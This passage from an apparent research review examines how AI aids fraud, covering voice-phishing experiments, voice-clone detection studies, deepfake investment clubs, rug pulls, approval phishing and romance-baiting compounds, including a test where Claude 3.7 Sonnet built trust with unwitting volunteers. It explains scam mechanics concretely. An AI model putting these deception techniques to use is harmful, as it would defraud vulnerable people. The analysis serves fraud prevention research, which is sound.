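In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether software could carry out a whole scam call. They gave GPT-4o a voice, a web browser and instructions for five scams, including emptying a crypto wallet and posing as the US Internal Revenue Service to obtain gift cards. A researcher played a victim who believed everything. The software succeeded in nine of 25 calls. It emptied the crypto wallet in two attempts out of five, and those calls took about two minutes and cost 12 cents each.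 Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords. Because the victim was willing from the start, the test did not measure how well the software could persuade people.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) mainly examines whether an AI caller can persuade people to reveal sensitive information. The researchers connected GPT-4-Turbo to speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a phone line. The system held calls with 240 paid participants, who played employees of an invented company and knew some of its secrets. Of these participants, 52% gave away sensitive information. The share was 77% among people who had received no warning about scam calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Since the secrets were invented, participants lost nothing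 by revealing them, and real customers would presumably guard a real password more carefully. The effect of the warnings is easier to trust because every group faced the same artificial situation.

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. The calls used six voice models, including products from Google, Meta and OpenAI, with human callers for comparison. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied. The most successful call, a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, reached 36%. But a human voice asking for a donation reached almost 33%, so the story may have mattered as much as the cloning.

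Calls about a MasterCard or Gmail account persuaded the fewest people, which suggests that a generic opening line works poorly for support impersonators. The Brooklyn caller's victims may therefore have needed something more, such as the login codes that arrived just before the phone rang. A test that uses recorded calls can't measure the effect of such preparation, or of an agent who answers questions for half an hour.

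Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the better voice models would make a profit of $1 to $3. Many scam callers work for far less than American wages, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of machines. But software can make many calls at once, so a hundred lines would make $100 to $300 an hour if enough people picked up.

The language models in the two 2024 experiments are several generations old, and current ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much stronger. Misheard passwords and clumsy browsing should cause fewer failures now, so the 2024 results probably understate what the software can do. However, the experiments used role-play and willing victims, which make people look easier to fool than they are.

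### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Voice cloning matters when the victim knows the voice being impersonated, such as that of a relative, an employer or a public figure. A fake support agent doesn't need it, because the customer has never heard the real agent.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a study that used a commercial service to clone 220 speakers and tested 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, they typically judged both to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people whose voices were similar. The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and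 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more accurate with longer clips, which gives a victim some reason to keep a caller talking.

These listeners were strangers to the speakers, and people who know a speaker well might notice more. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a test with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive, especially when the story was a family emergency. The study was small and relied on interviews, so it offers no reliable success rate, but it makes it harder to assume that familiarity protects people.

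Other experiments give very different accuracy figures. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 recordings of four short scam scripts and judged only 37.5% of them correctly, worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The clips came from only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so one human speaker with an odd delivery could have shifted the result. In the 4,100-person study, listeners labelled AI voices correctly about 70% of the time but recognised human callers as human in only 24% to 46% of cases. People who suspect every caller will detect many AI voices, but they will also reject genuine calls from their bank.

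Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that voice clones could sound as real as human recordings. Listeners also rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some as more trustworthy. Both qualities could help a scammer pose as a police officer or bank investigator. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the real people sound less natural. Brief training didn't improve listeners' accuracy in a 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. These studies give people little reason to trust their own judgment of whether a voice is real. Hanging up and calling back on a number they already know is safer.

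### Celebrities, officials and recovery agents

AI lets a giveaway scammer copy a celebrity's face and voice, and cloning a voice now costs very little. Barrington and colleagues describe a January 2024 phone campaign in which tens of thousands of Democratic voters heard a fake President Biden tell them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, with a service that sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. A crypto scammer who wants a fake Elon Musk to promise to return double what people send would face similar costs.

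Famous people may be harder to fake convincingly than strangers. Barrington and colleagues cite a study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time. A fake crypto giveaway can still work at that detection rate. If a million people watch it and 80% see through it, 200,000 are still fooled, and the scammer needs only a few of them to own crypto and act quickly. Herley argues that an absurd story helps scammers by putting off doubters early, but giveaway scammers don't have to correspond with doubters, so a more convincing fake should bring in more money.

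Live face replacement helps scammers convince victims who ask for proof on a video call. According to Burns Koven, vendors on Telegram sell face-swapping software to scammers. Fang and colleagues cite the case of a British engineering company that lost $25 million after a finance worker joined a video call with a deepfake of its chief financial officer. None of the experiments described here tested live video. Earlier studies of recorded clips disagree on how well people detect deepfakes, and some found that people do only slightly better than guessing. For now, the evidence that live face replacement is a major aid to fraud consists of reported incidents and the existence of a market for the software.

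Impersonators of officials use fear, as support impersonators do, but they don't need a customer list because a threat of arrest or a tax debt can apply to almost anyone. In the 4,100-person experiment, the odds of success were about three times as high for a call involving the police and a grandmother as for the MasterCard call. The callers in that scenario were human. A machine could also speak the language of whatever country it calls and handle the long calls that a frightened person might need.

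Fake recovery agents approach people who have lost crypto, pose as investigators, lawyers or police who can get it back, and ask for a fee or tax first. This is an advance-fee fraud like those in Mackenzie's typology, except that the victims hope only to get back what they had. The victims of the Brooklyn scheme would be natural targets, since investigators recovered so little. The scammers may know who lost money because they took part in the first theft, bought a list from the thieves, or saw victims asking for help online.

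Public blockchains make fraudulent recovery agents more believable, because anyone can look up a theft and quote its date, its amount and the address that received the coins. Victims may take these details as proof of official access. Accurate, relevant details of this kind made emails more convincing to the workers Francia and colleagues studied. A language model could turn the same records into a professional-looking report and then answer weeks of anxious messages about the supposed progress of the case. Both tasks used to take a person's time, so recovery fraud against people with small losses is likely to become more worthwhile for scammers.

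## Fake investment platforms and token schemes

Fake investment platforms attract people who hope to make money, whereas support impersonators frighten people into moving it. Their victims therefore want to pay, and *Deepfake Ads Funnel Investors Into WhatsApp Groups Controlled by Fake Financial Analysts* (Kathir, 2026) describes payments the customer wants to make as the hardest for banks to block. Token schemes also attract people who hope to profit, but their tokens exist and trade on working exchanges, so AI affects these schemes differently.

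### How a fake platform takes money

A fake investment platform is a website or app that looks like a trading service. Gangs buy a copy or build their own. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica costs a little over $200, a price the survivor had heard from a team leader. The seller reportedly supplied versions for laptops, tablets and phones, along with the source code. Even at ten times that price, a platform that took money from 300 people would cost less than $7 per victim.

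No trading takes place on the platform. The victim sends coins to the scammers' address or wires dollars to a bank account, and the website shows whatever balance the scammers choose. Victims usually start small, see a profit and often manage to withdraw some money, which can reassure a careful investor that the rest can be withdrawn too.

Letting victims withdraw a supposed profit costs the scammers little. In a hypothetical example, a victim deposits $1,000, sees the balance rise to $1,200 and withdraws all of it, leaving the scammers $200 worse off. If one in 50 such victims comes back and deposits $20,000, the scammers take in an average of $400 for every $200 they spend.

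The scammers then press for larger and more urgent deposits. According to the FBI, they offer loans to encourage bigger investments. Like the profits, such a loan can be just a number on the screen, but the victim has to repay it in real money.

When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes or fees, or claim that the account is frozen or the system has an error. The false balance makes the demand look reasonable. Someone who has deposited $50,000 and sees $200,000 on the screen may well pay a $30,000 "tax" to release it. A genuine broker could deduct a fee from the balance. Demanding payment to release the money is advance-fee fraud, which Mackenzie's typology treats as a separate family of scam.

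In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, brought a case against a supposed platform called CoinW6. The scheme promised returns of up to 3% a day. At 3% a day, compounded, $1,000 would become about $48 million in a year. The SEC alleged that when people tried to withdraw, the schemers demanded taxes or fees, claimed that a police inquiry had frozen the coins, or threatened blackmail over romantic WhatsApp messages.

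### Investment clubs

In romance baiting, a scammer grooms one person for weeks before mentioning the platform. In an investment-club scam, much of the grooming happens in a group chat, where newcomers watch other members appear to get rich. The same chat can persuade many people, so the scam takes less labour per victim.

In December 2025 the SEC (2025) sued four such clubs and the three platforms they promoted, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, alleging that they recruited Americans through social media adverts and took at least $14 million from them. The clubs operated on WhatsApp from January 2024 to January 2025. Each had a "professor" who commented on the economy and an "assistant" who dealt with members, according to the SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*. Other members praised the professor's tips and posted screenshots of winning trades. The Record's *SEC sues crypto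 firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* adds that these members were fictitious and the screenshots doctored.

The platforms then offered "Security Token Offerings", which supposedly let investors buy into businesses through tokens. One was for SatCommTech, a company that did not exist. Investors who wanted their money back were told that an SEC investigation was about to freeze their accounts, and they paid fees to withdraw it first. One of them wired more than $1 million in seven payments to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Another sent over $1.4 million to a bank in Indonesia.

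The SEC filed a similar complaint in September 2026 against two entities using the name Cryptoaiml. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reports that they allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people, or roughly $42,000 each. No court has ruled on the allegations. The leader of one WhatsApp group posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. Some investors sold employee stock options or drew on retirement accounts to take part.

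Some of Cryptoaiml's official-looking paperwork was genuine. Within 14 days of incorporating, the operators filed a Form D, which notifies the SEC of a share sale exempt from full registration, and registered with the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Neither step amounts to approval, but the website told investors that the SEC had certified the platform. The director named on the form apparently did not exist, and someone had forged the notary's certification of his signature. The operators moved about 96% of the money out in crypto, through four main wallets. The rest went through the bank accounts of small businesses, including one called Enjoy Time. The operators described these businesses as "market makers" or "cooperative suppliers".

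A second case, against a scheme called TSAI Capital, brought the alleged total to at least $15.3 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026). CNA's *At least S$3.6 million lost in investment scams involving chat groups* (2026) described the same kind of scam in Singapore, where adverts for free investment lessons led people into WhatsApp groups. Those losses occurred over about five weeks from the start of May. The FBI counted roughly 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million. That is about $100,000 per complaint, enough for scammers to pay people to spend a lot of time on each victim.

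### What AI makes cheaper

A deepfake advert uses the reputation of someone investors already trust. The Morocoin clubs allegedly used videos of prominent financial professionals, and the FBI says investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Making the video costs little, but the scammer must still pay for advertising. If it costs $100 in adverts to bring one person into a group, a famous face that doubled the response would cut that to $50, though none of these cases shows how much a famous face changes the response.

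AI can also write the websites, licences and company biographies, but this saves little, because copying a site was already cheap and Cryptoaiml's operators could take a real executive's life story from a public web page. Speed may matter more after a hosting company or regulator takes a site down, since the gang can quickly replace it with one that looks different.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* describes Check Point's investigation of OPCOPRO, a scam the security company discovered in October 2025. Adverts and texts impersonating real financial firms led people to WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where AI-generated experts discussed the markets. SC Media's *AI leveraged for Truman Show-esque investment fraud* reports that each group had nearly 90 members with AI-generated personas, who cheered successful trades. The scammers waited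 weeks before asking for money or personal details.

OPCOPRO's apps were available in the official Android and iPhone stores. They contained no trading software and only displayed a website that the scammers controlled, so the scammers could show any balance without hiding malicious code on the phone.

The fake members do the job of the paid actors in the Big Con's betting shop, and they now cost very little. If 90 of them each post twice a day for a month, the group needs 5,400 messages, which would take a person 90 hours to write at one minute each. A model that reads 3,000 tokens of chat before writing each 40-token message would cost under $2 at the list price of OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna.

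That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using AI, because a gang can paste one script into a hundred groups, and the Morocoin clubs had invented members with no reported use of chatbots to run them. But a gang can't use a fixed script to answer a newcomer's awkward question, or to have three other members share the same worry and then overcome it. A model could make it practical to build a separate group around each victim. Check Point's account is the clearest evidence that this has begun, but it comes from a single company that sells security products.

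### AI as the bait

In some of these scams, AI is mainly what the scammers claim to be selling. Cryptoaiml's operators allegedly told investors that their AI trading signals were 98% accurate and that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of their trading risk. Like the stolen race results in the Big Con, the 98% figure gave investors a reason to believe they could hardly lose. Romero's account of the complaint does not mention the scammers using AI tools themselves.

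The Morocoin case used AI both as a tool, in the deepfake adverts, and as bait, in the promise of "AI-generated signals". Reports differ on whether AI produced these tips. The Record wrote that the companies filled the chats with AI-generated tips, the SEC called the tips "supposedly" AI-generated, and The Hacker News (2025) said that the personas had falsely claimed an AI source for them. Someone counting AI-enabled frauds from news stories could easily misclassify the tips.

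The FBI's statistics have the same problem. Its 2025 report lists 4,356 investment complaints with an AI reference in a chapter on AI "used in cybercrime", but a complaint qualifies if it mentions AI at all. A Cryptoaiml victim's complaint about a fake trading bot would count, even if people wrote every message. An OPCOPRO victim who thought the other 90 members were human might not mention AI, and that complaint would be left out. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

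The two uses also need different responses. A better deepfake detector might catch the Morocoin adverts, but it would not stop a human scammer from falsely claiming to own a trading algorithm. Real advances in AI probably make that claim easier to believe, because an investor who has watched a chatbot do difficult work has less reason to doubt that a machine can predict prices.

### Approval phishing

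Approval phishing steals tokens the victim already holds, without requiring the victim to make a deposit. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a token's smart contract records which other addresses may move each owner's tokens. Decentralised exchanges need this permission to carry out a swap, so regular traders grant it often. The permission can cover an unlimited amount and usually lasts until the owner cancels it.

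The scammer's website presents the signature request as something harmless, such as collecting a reward or checking a wallet. The victim keeps the seed phrase secret and sends nothing, but signing gives the scammer permission to move the tokens, either immediately or after the balance has grown. Leaving the website or changing a password does not cancel this permission. A fake investment platform can use the same trick by asking the victim to connect a wallet instead of making a deposit.

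Free tokens are a common pretext. In June 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending users of the Hedera network digital collectibles disguised as free rewards. AI can write the accompanying message, imitate a known service's website and answer a hesitant user's questions. It adds little to the theft itself, which depends on the victim signing a single request. People sign such requests routinely, so a scammer may need less persuasion here than for a large deposit.

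### Token schemes

In a token scheme, the scammer's profit comes from other traders. Many decentralised exchanges set prices using a pool that holds some of the new token and some of an established coin. Each trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. The invented examples below ignore trading fees.

A developer planning a fast rug pull puts 1,000,000 new tokens and $10,000 worth of an established coin into a pool, so the token starts at one cent. Buyers then swap $40,000 worth of the established coin for 800,000 tokens, which leaves $50,000 and 200,000 tokens in the pool and raises the price to 25 cents. At that price, the buyers' tokens appear to be worth $200,000. The developer withdraws everything in the pool and has $40,000 more than he started with, while the buyers are left with tokens they cannot sell.

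AI can name the token, write its website and post enthusiastically about it. It can't provide the first $10,000, but the developer recovers that money even if nobody buys, so a failed launch costs little beyond fees. Attracting buyers is harder. Mackenzie found that holders promoted every token relentlessly, so machine-written posts have to compete with heavy existing promotion.

In a slow rug pull, the developer also keeps 1,000,000 tokens for himself, which cost him nothing to create. Selling them all at once into the $50,000 pool would bring in about $41,700 and push the price below one cent. If he sells 20,000 at a time, each sale brings in about $4,500 and lowers the price by 17%. When buyers treat the dip as a bargain and put the same amount back in, the price recovers and he can sell again. Fifty such sales would bring in about $227,000.

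Reassurance helps the developer by bringing in new money and discouraging existing holders from selling, which would take money from the same pool the developer draws on. The developers Mackenzie describes praised "diamond hands", the willingness to hold on through a fall, and he notes that a slow rug pull is hard to tell from an ordinary bad investment while it is happening. If a model does the reassuring, the developer's time no longer limits it, but each token still needs its own stream of buyers.

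In a pump and dump, a group buys a token before promoting it to its followers. For example, the group might buy 200,000 tokens from the same fresh pool for $2,500, after which its followers put in $37,500. The group then sells for $25,000, ten times what it paid. If the followers all sell afterwards, they get back a total of $15,000. If they had put in $87,500 instead, the group's tokens would have sold for about $66,700. The group's profit would nearly triple on 2.3 times as much follower money, so it has a strong reason to spend on promotion, including AI-generated followers and endorsements.

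Mackenzie's fieldwork ended before chatbots could plausibly run a Telegram group, but the stock market offers some more recent evidence. The SEC warns that fraudsters use group chats to pump shares, and InvestmentNews reports that shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of a $950 million pump and dump driven by deepfakes. If that accusation is correct, a convincing fake endorsement can attract buyers to a share that already trades, but a new token has no existing market, and promoters of rival tokens can buy the same software.

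## Romance baiting

Romance baiting relies on conversation more than any other scam in the typologies. Gressel and colleagues describe in detail how gangs organise those conversations, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. They then tested whether an LLM could do the longest part of the job.

Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 had senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recordings for safety. People who escaped and got help may not be typical of those still inside. Low-level workers also see little of a gang's finances, so the interviews are better evidence about daily work than about costs.

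### Hook, Line and Sinker

Gressel and colleagues call the stages Hook, Line and Sinker, for contact, trust-building and extraction. During the Hook, operators send texts that look like messages to a wrong number, or approach people from dating and social media profiles. They often create these profiles with someone else's identity, which costs $70 to $100. They then persuade promising targets to move to an encrypted app, where the original platform can no longer detect the scam.

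The Line stage lasts weeks or months. The operator poses as an attractive, self-made and often wealthy person, writes to the victim every day and gradually starts offering financial guidance. In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake investment platform.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and numbers that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 of them (87%) worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 40 or so handled the Sinker, money laundering, software and management. The researchers apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this single division. Splitting the work this way seems to be more widespread, since interviewees consistently described junior workers handing victims over after winning their trust.

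The handover of chats from junior workers to senior staff makes automation easier. The invented lover belongs to the gang, so a new person can continue the chat from its record. A gang could replace the junior worker with an AI model without changing what the senior staff do. The work also depends little on individual talent. One survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue, and being taught about personality types and how to give the target "emotional value".

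### Whom the operators drop

Because the Line takes so long, operators try to reserve it for people who are likely to pay a lot. After the first few conversations, the team decided whether to continue based on whether the person had money and seemed easy to manipulate. Signs of the latter included loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. Operators dropped people who were poor or sceptical, rarely answered, or never warmed to them.

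Some compounds spend days rather than weeks on each target. The Associated Press's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he was given four days per target. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets in a month.

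He cannot have held a real conversation with most of them. If he talked to 100 people at a time and gave each four days, he could get through about 750 in a month, or 1.5% of the list. The rest probably received little more than an opening message. So most of the filtering happens when people don't reply, before any operator has to judge whether they are rich or gullible.

Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a widowed tailor in Kurdistan. Strict screening for wealth would probably have excluded them both, but cheap translation may have made such people worth contacting. However, the records list his targets, who may not be the people who paid.

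A model that handled the Line could keep talking to doubters and people with modest savings at little cost, but the Myanmar division would still have only about 40 senior people. If ten times as many victims reached the end of the Line, the screening would move to the handover, where those 40 would have to choose among them. They would pass over someone with $500 to lose only while an hour of a senior scammer's time was worth more than that.

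### What the workers use AI for

From late 2024 into 2025, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers routinely pasted text into ChatGPT to polish drafts, translate messages and write replies based on the chat so far, then copied the results back into their chats. They also routinely used software that replaced the operator's face on short video calls. The study calls a practice routine if at least 26 of the 34 participants mentioned it. At most 11 described trials of automation, such as model-written opening messages or one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a system that ran the whole Line or a complete scam.

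These interviews were partly about AI, and several insiders may have worked for the same gangs, so the unanimous answer doesn't mean that every compound uses ChatGPT. But a freed Kenyan worker gives a similar account in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He describes a room of several hundred forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans. Reuters could not verify every detail, but his story matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers it had interviewed.

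OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes Cambodian accounts that mainly translated chats between Chinese and the victim's language. Some of the chats ended with the target calling it a scam. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a larger Cambodian network that also used ChatGPT to support fake personas and manage its staff. Users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and made job adverts for "chatters" that promised flights, meals and visas. A gang with automated chat would have little need to recruit chatters. OpenAI can't observe gangs that run open models on their own computers, so its cases may miss the most automated operations.

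Specialist suppliers have built AI into software for the compounds. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, examines two sets of these tools. One translates chats in more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that helps a worker pose as a professional in an unfamiliar field. The other sends automated replies across 15 platforms and keeps a record of each target, so that one worker can pass a victim to another. It also gives managers reports on their workers and on shifts in the targets' emotions. Di Girolamo relied largely on source code, websites and a job advert, which show what the software can do but not how often workers let it reply unsupervised.

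Even on video calls, romance baiting still relies on a person to charm the victim, while software changes that person's face. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) reports on adverts for people to appear on these deepfake calls. The job involves about a hundred live calls a day, which leaves only a few minutes for each victim.

### Why compounds still use people

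Insiders saw the low cost of trafficked labour as the main barrier to full automation. It doesn't stop gangs from having workers copy and paste text between a chatbot and their chats with victims. A worker with a free ChatGPT account already gets translation and fluent drafts, so paying for automated access to a model would save a gang only the labour, which costs it very little.

Gangs may even make money from the forced workers themselves. The Max Planck Society's *How to fight human trafficking and online scams* describes operators who withhold workers' wages and demand ransoms from their families. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Koorimannil paid for his release after about a month of forced scamming. In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), Yisroel Mirsky, one of Gressel's co-authors, argues that this income may explain why gangs don't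 yet feel forced to automate.

Suppose that keeping a worker costs $300 a month, the invented figure used earlier, and that his family pays $3,000 for his release after ten months. The ransom covers everything the gang spent on him, so his conversations cost the gang nothing and no model could be cheaper. A model would still help the gang if it drew in more victims than the worker or attracted less police attention.

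Gangs also keep people on the Sinker because a mistake there can waste weeks of preparation. The researchers expect this to continue after the earlier stages are automated. Elsewhere in the same paper they call full automation inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Their evidence supports the more modest forecast that gangs will automate the Hook and the Line but still use people for the Sinker.

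### The seven-day experiment

To test whether a model could handle the Line, Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten others dropped out, leaving 14 women and eight men from 12 countries. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online.

Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an LLM, which was mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both partners followed week-long plans based on scam playbooks, although the chats stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then answered questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner, and the researchers told them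 about the deception.

| | LLM partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Installed the app on request | 46% | 18% |
| Share of participants' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

The trust result is the stronger one. Participants trusted the LLM partner more overall, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if they trusted both partners equally (p = 0.007). The LLM's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and in how connected participants felt. Its lead on reliability was smaller and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants called the LLM partner a good listener, and one found its company "almost addictive".

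Only about ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the LLM's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues give no p-value for this difference. Every participant received both requests, so the p-value depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, a standard paired test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference.

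The requests also differed, since the human partner suggested a puzzle game and the LLM partner suggested a productivity app that it said it had written. Greenberg reports that the researchers used different apps so that participants would not become suspicious. But someone who would ignore a game might well try a friend's own app as a favour. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have shown how much of the gap came from the request.

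The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so Greenberg overstates their preparation by describing the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Real operators have months of practice, and some work under the threat of violence. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI and social engineering, goes further and cites the 46% and 18% as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators", although the experiment compared a model with briefly trained beginners.

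Participants also received a small payment and had to keep chatting, whereas most real targets never reply, so the results don't apply to the Hook. The 46% covers only people who stayed for the whole week. Counting all ten dropouts as refusals lowers the rates to about 31% for the LLM and 13% for the human. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger, and the researchers say their figure doesn't predict financial losses.

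Some of the study's limitations may have made the models look weaker than they would be in a real scam. The participants probably knew more about technology than typical victims do, and a real operator has months to build trust. The models tested are also far behind current ones.

According to Greenberg, only one participant realized without help that a partner was a chatbot. Once the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Picking the machine out of two partners is also easier than becoming suspicious of one, and a real victim has no second partner for comparison. Either way, the participants had noticed enough to tell the partners apart but had explained it away at the time. A well-timed warning might therefore help people more than the low rate of unaided detection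 suggests.

### Other tests of machine-made closeness

A larger experiment supports the finding on trust, with an important exception. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 492 German university students. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a supposed partner of the same gender. Either real students or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers in advance.

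Among participants who thought their partner was human, those who discussed deep subjects felt closer to the AI than to the real students (average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85, p = 0.028). Those who made small talk felt closer to the humans (4.33, against 3.82 for the AI), though that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of conversation, participants felt equally close to the AI and the humans. The AI's advantage appeared only when the questions invited intimacy, as the Line of a romance-baiting scam does.

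Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in building closeness to its openness. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. People hold back with strangers because revealing too much is risky, a risk a model doesn't face. The answers were written in advance, so the advantage could not have come from listening well, the quality Gressel's participants praised. A scam chatbot could both disclose freely and listen well.

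The study's human answers came from only six students, so a few reserved people could have lowered the human score. Unlike scammers, those students were also not trying to win anyone over. Participants felt less close to a partner they believed to be an AI, whether or not it was one, so the scam becomes less effective once the victim suspects a machine.

Other work on long conversations is harder to apply to victims. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) uses language models to play both scammer and target, and notes that this method may miss human emotions and knowledge. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that poses as a victim and keeps real scammers talking. It shows that a model can sustain a long deception outside the laboratory. But scammers hope to be paid, so they have a reason to overlook odd replies that might put off a lonely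 person.

### Signs of full automation

None of these sources documents a romance-baiting operation that runs without people. Ling Li, another of Gressel's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some scam centres and may eventually take over later steps. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that many security specialists fear fully automated scams will soon be common, which implies they are not common yet.

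In the closest case, security researchers found a network of dating apps with AI-generated personas, where users bought virtual coins to keep the conversation going (El Khyat, 2026, *AI has officially entered the dating scam business*). The app collects the money, so the gang needs no senior staff to talk a victim into a large deposit. If the insiders are right that the Sinker is the hardest stage to automate, scams without one should be automated first, and this network fits that pattern.

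Small groups can already use AI to disguise themselves. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, October 2026) reported that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman had admitted to a dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video and reached victims in 25 American states, Germany and Austria. The case shows that an international romance fraud doesn't need a scam compound, but using AI-driven video is very different from automating the conversations with victims.

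Automated operations would also be harder to find. Much of the evidence about compounds comes from former workers, such as Koorimannil and most of Gressel's interviewees. A gang that used software instead of hundreds of captives would have fewer people who might talk to a journalist. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it would be for a crime with more witnesses.

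### What automation would mean for trafficked workers

So far AI seems to have made captive workers more useful to the gangs. Recruiters have long looked for people who speak foreign languages. PBS quotes the head of the UN's migration agency as saying that many victims speak English very well and have graduate degrees, and that they come from more than 80 countries. Di Girolamo points out that translation software lets operators recruit people whatever languages they speak. That enlarges the group that traffickers can exploit and may draw in poorer people with less schooling, who often have fewer ways to get help.

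The industry does not appear to be shrinking. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown near the Thai border in late 2025, according to the Associated Press. Each worker can now handle more conversations, so a gang needs fewer people to handle the same number. But if extra conversations are profitable, the gang has a reason to keep all its workers and contact more targets.

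That would change if a model could run the Line alone. In the Myanmar division, about 260 of the 300 jobs would be at risk. Traffickers would have less reason to abduct new people, but those already inside could be in more danger, because once they no longer earned money from chats, gangs could profit from them only through ransom or other forced work. Gangs might demand ransoms sooner, or move people to jobs such as appearing on video calls. This is a guess, but it is a reason to plan rescues before the work disappears. Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity for people forced into scamming, which would also make it safer for them to come forward while their knowledge is current.

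Automation would make the gangs easier to hide, because the 40 or so people left in an automated version of the Myanmar division would fit into an ordinary office. Erin West, a former Californian prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that outsiders see the industry mainly through its compounds and that the same work could move into a two-bedroom apartment. Some of it already happens at small sites. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists flats, villas, small offices and even prisons among today's scam centres.

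Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure on the compounds to speed up the move to AI models. According to The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Interpol officials expect scam centres to evolve instead of disappearing, partly because expansion costs little, which makes operators more willing to risk being caught. Raids are still worthwhile because they free people, but a gang that has lost its building can start again with software if it still has its senior scammers and launderers.

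## How earlier forecasts from scam typologies turned out

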